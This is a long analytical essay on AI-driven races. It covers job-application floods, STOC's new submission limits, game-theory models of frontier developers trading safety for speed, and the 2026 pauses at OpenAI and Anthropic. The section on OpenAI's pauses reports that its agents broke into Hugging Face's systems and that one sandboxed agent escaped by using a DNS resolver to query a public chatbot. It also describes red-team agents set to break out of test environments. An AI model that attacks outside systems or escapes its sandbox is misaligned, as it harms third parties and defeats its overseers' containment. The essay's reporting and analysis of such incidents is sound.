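AI also makes it easier to apply for jobs. Suppose 100 people are applying for 100 jobs, and each employer has time to read ten applications. If everyone applies for ten jobs, employers can read them all. If everyone uses AI to apply for all 100, each employer receives 100 applications and still reads only ten, so each person still has about ten read. Someone who sent ten while everyone else sent 100 would have only about one read, and someone who sent 100 while everyone else sent ten would have about 92 read. Each applicant therefore does better by sending more, whatever the others do, but they get no more attention when they all do it.

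It is less clear how much anyone loses. AI makes extra applications easy to send, and some may reach jobs the applicant would otherwise have missed. But employers may lose useful information, because applying for only ten jobs out of 100 used to show some interest in each, and a carefully written letter used to show some effort. If this leads to worse matches between people and jobs, applicants could be better off with a limit on how many applications each person sends.

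Employers can respond by having AI read every application, which gives applicants even more reason to send as many as they can. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that many companies use AI for a first look at candidates, and some for the first interview (Fortnow 2026, *How Will We Judge?*). He thinks AI would read candidates' papers and references more thoroughly than university departments do, especially for people from less familiar universities. But he complains that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes them less informative. A commenter replied that he would ignore any letter he could tell was written by AI.

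Recruiters may lose skills as well. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters said they had become reluctant to do parts of their job without AI, and some of the more junior ones seemed afraid that they couldn't. Others used ChatGPT to learn new things at work. The interviews do not measure whether employers make worse hires or applicants spend longer looking for a job.

An employer can deal with a flood of applications without its rivals' agreement. It can set candidates a short task or meet them earlier, although this may put off some good candidates. A job site could limit how many applications each person sends in a week, which would apply to all its users at once.

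### When papers are cheap to write

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced a limit of this kind. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 conference writes that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

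The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. Other conferences were already growing quickly. Submissions rose by 50 percent in a year at SODA and by 66 percent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The 99-member STOC committee debated its options and voted for several experimental rules:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
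- Authors must give their names, and all submissions are public.
- An author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

The committee could act quickly because it controls acceptance at STOC, which authors are competing for. It can reject any paper that breaks the rules, and each author knows that everyone else submitting faces the same limit. Its members also had a personal reason to act, since an increase from 800 papers to 1,600 would have raised each member's share from about eight to about sixteen. The most important rules are also easy to check, because the committee can count an author's papers and watch a video without working out who used AI.

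The rules have not kept submissions down to their earlier level. STOC's public list from November showed 1,665 papers, more than twice as many as before and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought likely. The final number may be lower, because the list predates the video deadline of 16 November and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat papers without a video as withdrawn. Without the rules, there might have been many more submissions. The five-paper limit seems to matter to some people, as submissions 36 to 40 on the list all share one author. But the limit is per author, so a thousand people writing alone could still submit 5,000 papers.

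It is too early to know whether the rules improve the papers or the talks. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, according to STOC's call for papers, and the conference is in June. Fortnow expects the video rule to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but worries that it could count against non-native English speakers. This concern is serious because the instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper just because the talk is poor. Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that the five-paper limit may hurt students whose adviser is on many papers.

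The disclosure rule may achieve the least. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) understands that admitting to AI use will not count against a paper, so authors have no reason to lie, but he asks what anyone is supposed to do with the information. Fortnow points out that if departments start using disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

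CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, has a rule aimed more directly at the burden on reviewers. Each author can submit up to 25 papers, but only one of those can lack an author with enough publishing experience to review for the conference. People who submit many papers therefore need a co-author who can share the reviewing.

These limits don't change the main reason researchers write so many papers, which is that universities reward it. Fortnow repeats the saying "Deans can't read but they can count", and says that computer scientists also count papers too often. He quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example by asking them to explain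 the mathematics at a blackboard.

A department could adopt this three-paper limit alone without losing much, and might even choose better people. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate to upload a single paper, though he is not sure his colleagues always read it. But candidates apply to many departments, and they will keep writing extra papers as long as enough of them count those papers. Even if every department adopted the limit, a candidate could still write ten papers and submit the best three, but the extra papers would help much less than they do now, especially if the candidate had to explain the chosen three in person.

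## The race between AI developers

No committee sets limits for frontier developers as STOC's does for researchers. But developers, unlike rival researchers, have a selfish reason to be careful, because an accident with very capable AI could ruin the company that caused it along with everyone else. Three models of whether that reason is strong enough to slow a race give conflicting results.

### Trading safety for speed

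*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster.

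A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not care who wins. The number µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is large, cutting precautions does little to help a weak team catch up.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both took every precaution, each would have a 50 percent chance of winning safely. But if either team cut its safety level to 0.9 while the other did not, it would win 56 percent of the time and its chance of winning safely would rise to 51 percent, so both teams have an incentive to cut safety.

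Teams stop lowering their safety levels when the gain from a further cut equals the loss. Suppose all *n* teams have the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its own by a tiny amount *x* becomes *x*/µ more likely to win. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so its expected payoff rises by *xse*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *x* to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), or 0.75 in the example. Each team then has a 37.5 percent chance of winning safely, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

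The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, keeping µ at 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

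Hostility makes a race more dangerous because losing is worse. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. But adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability, at 6, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams cut precautions in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

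Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams in their model are safest when none of them knows anything about capabilities, including its own. A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. However, the teams choose a safety level once and cannot change it when they see what a rival is doing.

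### Rivals that can slow down and wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any time, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, below 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability increases.

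Suppose a year of development at top speed raises a firm's profit by about 40 percent and lowers its rival's by about 20 percent. Safety research moves at half of top speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 20 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's annual profit growth by about 10 percentage points, which it can weigh against the yearly risk of disaster. For simplicity, assume this risk stays the same as AI gets further ahead of safety research.

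| Yearly disaster rate once AI outruns safety research | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing |
| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The lower boundary, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the growth both firms give up by pacing together. The upper boundary, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a leader gives up by pacing while its rival keeps racing. Above the upper boundary, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two boundaries, the firms are in an assurance game, so whether they race can depend on trust.

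These firms care only about their own profits, so they can show restraint without a conscience. But they also ignore harm to everyone else. In the example, both would race at a disaster rate of 9 percent a year, however many people the disaster killed. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took harm to others into account.

Suppose the disaster rate is 15 percent and two firms are level with each other but ahead of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, they would pause only if the research could catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they would race, because a pause would stop their profits from growing while the AI they already had remained dangerous. At a rate of 25 percent, they would accept a pause of up to about two years. Firms that put off an agreement to pause may therefore find later that neither still wants one.

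Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth to match it. If safety research moved at three-quarters of top speed, the boundaries in the table would fall to 5 and 10 percent.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival responds. At a disaster rate of 12 percent, pacing would last only if each firm could discover the other's cheating within about a year. At 15 percent, it would survive a delay of about three years, and above 20 percent it would survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company, as Amodei proposed in September, could shorten the delay.

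### A disaster that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Suppose two companies can each deploy an AI system worth 20 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 8, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 100.

A company that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12. If its rival deploys first, it gets none of the benefit but faces the same disaster, so it can expect −20. It would rather lose 12 than 20, so it deploys. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the figures would be −192 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 8. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice because the expected loss from it is the same in both cases.

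With these numbers, each company wants to deploy first once the AI is worth more than 10. A company with no rival would wait until the AI was worth 35, when it could expect to break even. A planner who counted both companies' losses would wait until it was worth 60. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region", because companies deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the disaster cost 1,000, the region would stretch from 10 to 260.

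Good intentions can make the race worse. Suppose a company believes its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 percent. By deploying first, it expects to cut the risk of disaster from 30 to 20 percent, a benefit equal to a tenth of the disaster's harm, so it would deploy even if the AI were otherwise worth nothing to it. The more it fears a disaster, the larger this benefit becomes, and each company may believe that it is the safer one. Tan cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

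Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make the winner share its gains with the loser. If the loser got about 42 percent, companies in the example would wait until the AI was worth 60. The second is to make a company put up its own money, which it would lose if its AI proved unsafe. A stake of 200, twice the cost of the disaster, would also make it wait until the AI was worth 60. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller stake would still help. With 40 at stake, the company would wait until the AI was worth 20 instead of 10.

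The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither company deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than −12, so a company that expected its rival to wait would want to wait too. With this option included, companies in the suicide region are in an assurance game. Tan answers that the race is already under way and each side should assume its rival will accelerate. That assumption may be right, but the model does not show that rivals must behave that way.

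### What a company achieves by holding back

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a different result for the same stakes. If a safe win is worth 20 and a disaster is worth −100, enmity is 20/120, or about 0.17, and two teams that did not know their capabilities would take every precaution. A worse disaster would lower enmity further, because the teams would have more to fear from an accident than from each other.

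The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a company can achieve by being careful. The prospect of a worse disaster can deter a company only if the company can make that disaster less likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes more precautions makes its own AI safer if it wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for both firms, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's, a company achieves nothing by waiting, because its rival deploys AI that is just as risky.

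The models also differ on whether rivals should know more about one another. Such knowledge is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams cannot respond to what a rival does, but useful in Fudenberg and Koh's, where a firm can threaten to race if the other cheats. Tan expects monitoring to make a race less intense while both sides are far from the finish. Near the end, a company that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

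Frontier developers release new models often and can see much of what their rivals release, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit their situation better than a model of a single irreversible choice. But if developers expect one breakthrough, such as AI that automates AI research, to settle the race for good, Tan's model would fit better. Developers who disagree about whether one breakthrough will settle the race could see the same danger and disagree about whether restraint is possible.

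### How safety policies treat rivals

AI companies have had to decide what they would do if they were careful and a rival was not, and some have published their answer in their safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that when Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

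OpenAI took a different approach when it updated its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

- It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
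- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The conditions rule out quietly copying a careless rival, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk may also be easier to meet than it seems, because once a dangerous system is available, each developer can argue that one more adds little danger, much as the disaster cancels out in Tan's model. If several developers reason this way in turn, the combined risk could still grow.

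On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be able to carry out safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

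The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise because of a competitive penalty that it expected but had not yet suffered. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

In a post explaining the decision, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might also be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organization RAND, which had described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

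The new policy does include some commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
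| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table includes no promise by Anthropic to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when restraint is hardest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarizes the change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The policy's wording is looser than that, because the promise lapses once a careless competitor is about to develop a comparable model, even if that competitor has released nothing.

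Anthropic revised this part of the policy in April and described the changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new wording, under which the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The changes make clear that Anthropic is free to pause, but a rival cannot rely on it to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to both Anthropic and its critics. Between the two boundaries, a firm loses by pacing while its rival races, so a promise to pause whatever happens would hurt the firm that made it and perhaps be hard to believe. But the firms could settle on pacing if each expected the other to pace. A public promise might help create that expectation, and withdrawing one might weaken it.

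OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have become critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI still used the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and concluded that Astra had reached that level of danger.

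By December, OpenAI was using an argument much like Anthropic's to call for common rules. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company wants developers to prove their safeguards work before going past agreed limits on capability. OpenAI argued that a developer holding back alone could lose ground, which explains why a company might not stop alone but doesn't explain why one that fears the race should try to lead it.

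### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends taking part in the race on the grounds that a leading company can change what its rivals want to do. He accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards to compete until standards are lower than any of them wanted. But he thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its responsible practices to attract staff. Its published analyses of risk can also help the public oversee the industry.

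He gives recruitment as evidence. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In the two-firm table at the start, a firm gained 1 point by racing, whatever its rival did. If being the only careful firm also wins staff and customers worth more than 1 point from the rival, each firm does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Both then hold back without any agreement. The race to the top is therefore the claim that, for some safety practices, a company faces a larger competitive penalty for going without them than for adopting them.

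Anthropic's own record supports this for some practices. In its February post, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies had added filters similar to its own against bioweapons misuse. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for these rules. In a more recent example, Amodei proposed outside evaluators and Altman soon promised to adopt them.

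This does not show that Anthropic caused all these changes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written safety frameworks anyway, and Amodei does not name the practices that candidates mentioned or the companies that copied them. The practices that spread were also fairly affordable. Anthropic said it had introduced stronger safeguards, including the bioweapon filters, at a reasonable cost. Its promise to pause could have cost it far more, and Anthropic abandoned that promise. Anthropic's influence can also weaken commitments, since rivals may find it easier to refuse one that Anthropic has given up.

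Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works better when a company is in the lead, because it can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to serve its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Proving this would require estimating both how much Anthropic has sped up AI development and how much safer it has made AI.

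In one example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams know nothing about capabilities, and adding a third raises the chance of disaster from 25 to 50 percent. The third team would have to reduce everyone's enmity by a third to bring the risk back to 25 percent. It might also offset the added risk by publishing better safety methods, a possibility the model leaves out, although its rivals could respond by taking fewer precautions.

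Amodei also rejects the motive that Tan describes. He writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet he opposes a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is much the same argument applied to states.

In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. A company might therefore choose to stay slightly behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a company in second place does not add to it directly. But when the risk of disaster is moderate, between the two boundaries, the leader would have reason to slow down only if it expected its pursuer to stop racing after catching up.

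## What happens when one company slows down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In June, before these slowdowns, Anthropic had repeated its warning that a slowdown by one company could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The slowdowns were short, but they give some idea of how much slowing down alone hurts a frontier developer's competitive position.

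### What a company stands to lose

Customers may leave a company that slows down if they expect its rivals to have better models soon. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that some start-ups became uneasy when Anthropic and OpenAI talked of slowing down. A company can count lost sales but can't be sure what caused them. In September, however, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using its new model, Astra, so heavily, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that is already turning customers away loses little at first by delaying its next model.

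Investors' reactions to a slowdown show up in prices. After Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September and Altman agreed, assets linked to OpenAI fell 7 percent on the trading platform HyperliquidX and those linked to Anthropic fell 2.8 percent, according to 张's *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*. But traders were reacting to the prospect of the whole industry slowing down, not just one company. OpenAI's larger fall may also reflect its decision not to go public this year. Anthropic was still pursuing a listing at a $2 trillion valuation, according to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026).

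Being listed on the stock market could increase the penalty for slowing down. 张 quotes the CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa, who argues that much of both companies' valuation depends on continued progress at the frontier, especially with freely downloadable models close behind. A listed company that told shareholders it needed to slow down would give them a reason to sell.

The number of resignations at a company doesn't show why people left. A researcher with no model to train may join a rival that is still training one, while another may leave because the company will not slow down. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with staff after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Slowing down may therefore have helped OpenAI keep some of its staff.

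Influence over government rules is harder to measure. CA23 (2026) concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique of the company, that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence". OpenAI does not seem to have lost much of this influence by pausing briefly. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend a White House meeting on 29 September while training was on hold.

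The chance that a less careful rival takes the lead matters most for safety, and nobody can measure it directly. Companies do not show one another their unreleased models, so even the leader has to guess how far ahead it is. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. Even a company that knew its exact lead would not know how much more dangerous the rival's AI would be.

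### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause began in late July, after hundreds of its AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The warning signs about Astra were another reason to slow down. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, some of the work had resumed, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

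Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). After the pause, OpenAI will still be running its new monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. At that rate, a company that monitored all its model activity would need six units of computing power to do work that an unmonitored rival could do with five.

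刘 describes competitors as still speeding up at the time. Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI, whose revenue grew 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. The pause cannot have caused these results, because it came after the quarter ended in June. OpenAI therefore slowed down while it was behind its main rival in sales, when it had most reason to worry about falling further behind.

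OpenAI paused again after an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the summer's security improvements had not been enough. This time OpenAI stopped running its most capable models as well as training them. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks.

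During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work benefited other companies too.

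Neither Reuters nor Beaumont mentions a rival that stopped training in response, although several rivals had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down the week before the incident. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already disagreed with the call. The fall in OpenAI-linked assets came before this pause, so it does not show what investors thought of the pause.

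Both pauses followed incidents that embarrassed OpenAI and harmed other organizations. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever its rivals do. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for about two weeks without an agreement. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop to prevent a harm that fell mainly on other people.

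### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay is meant to give it time to improve security and alignment (how reliably AI systems act as people intend). Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more powerful.

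Amodei opposes a full stop but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be safe. That promise applies whatever rivals do, but it depends entirely on the company's own judgement, and a company under competitive pressure has reason to stay optimistic.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly automates AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research is continuing in the meantime, so most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities goes on. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Without correcting for this, the model implies that every two or three weeks of postponed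 pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by one day.

The same model suggests that waiting before using each new AI model for research causes a longer delay, because the wait recurs. The table gives the median delays if the wait applied the whole time AI is automating AI research. Amodei proposes the longer wait as part of a law.

| Wait before a new model can help with capabilities research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
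|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic has not promised to keep its 14-day wait for that long. They suggest that if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose little of its technical lead from a training delay that postponed dangerous capabilities by 2 or 3 days, although customers may wait longer for the next model. A delay of two to four weeks would do more for safety, but it could use up most of a lead that was already under a month.

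It is too early to know how investors will respond. By December, OpenAI was calling for shared safety checks, which is different from delaying one of its own training runs.

### The case against stopping alone

Some critics argue that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop building more powerful AI even if others carry on, and that employees who take it seriously should quit. Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in his essay *Against SURA*.

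Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, his Plan C is for careful companies to be ahead and use their lead to make AI safe before less careful ones catch up. The table lists his main premises and the replies to them, both taken from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026).

| Alexander's premise | Mowshowitz's reply |
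|---|---|
| A global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in Plan C. | True, and Alexander's strongest point. |
| People should work for a pause while also preparing for Plan C. | True for the world as a whole, but not obviously for each person or group. |
| Pressing careful companies to stop alone ruins Plan C. | Extreme versions could. Reasonable ones probably help even Plan C, though this is uncertain. |
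| Stopping alone makes sense only on certain assumptions, such as that alignment under Plan C is almost hopeless or that racing uses up valuable time. | These are important reasons to stop, but there could be others. |
| Stopping alone makes a global pause less likely too. | People who quit AI companies and raise the alarm do help. |

Whether someone thinks a careful company should stop can depend on how optimistic they are about Plan C. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would have a 90 percent chance of ending well, while Plan C, without a pause, has a 50 percent chance of ending well. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54 percent. If the company's stopping cut Plan C's chance of success by a fifth, to 40 percent, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 28 percent to make up for the loss. If Plan C had only a 10 percent chance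 of success and stopping cut it to 8, raising the chance of a pause to about 12 percent would be enough. Two people could therefore agree on how much stopping would raise the chance of a pause, and on the fraction by which it would cut Plan C's chance of success, and still disagree about whether to stop.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, but resume them if nobody follows. Meanwhile, its researchers would work on alignment and products, so the company could keep them and continue earning money. It could also define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

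In the assurance game from earlier, a company risks less by pausing for a fixed time than by stopping for good. Each player gets 4 a round if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a player who holds back alone gets 1. Suppose a company values each round at 80 percent of the one before, and pauses for one round to see whether its rival will follow. It loses 1 in that round. If the rival then holds back for good, the company gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 8 today, so it comes out 7 ahead. If the rival does not follow, the company goes back to racing and has lost only 1. The pause is worth trying if the rival is more than 12.5 percent likely to follow. A company that stopped for good would lose 5 if its rival never followed, so stopping is worthwhile only if that likelihood is above about 42 percent.

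This assumes that the company can return to its old position after a failed pause. If the lost round also set it back half a point in every later round, it would lose 3 points in total from a failed pause, and the chance of the rival following would have to be above 30 percent.

A company can make a conditional promise to pause once its rivals do. Alexander thinks such promises are easier to obtain than a pause by one company, because the company loses nothing while it waits. Irving disagrees, because a company keeping the promise has to decide whether its rivals have really slowed down and how they would respond to its next move. The evidence will be ambiguous, and he thinks companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. A pause by one company needs only that company's decision, so it may be easier to get even though the company loses more by pausing.

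### Who counts as the careful company

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it first. An openly nationalistic developer could say the same. Buterin draws on Alexander's earlier writing, which urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone. Racing is the second kind of method, because it is open to anyone who believes in their own good intentions.

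A race can result when each company believes its own AI is safer than its rivals', as in Tan's model. Some companies may still be more careful than others. Plan C could work if one company really were much safer than the rest and outsiders could tell which one.

Alexander replied that his first choice is still a mutual pause by governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he does not think the next step should be to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". Pace (2026) quotes his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He admits that none of his comparisons is a perfect match.

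Pace thinks Alexander's comparisons leave out the danger that the careful company itself creates. He compares the company to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, then defeat the cartels and restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would still want to stop the militia. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careful company's AI would make the world safer than a rival's would, while Pace's fits better if whoever builds such AI first is likely to lose control of it.

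### Whether the time would be worth having

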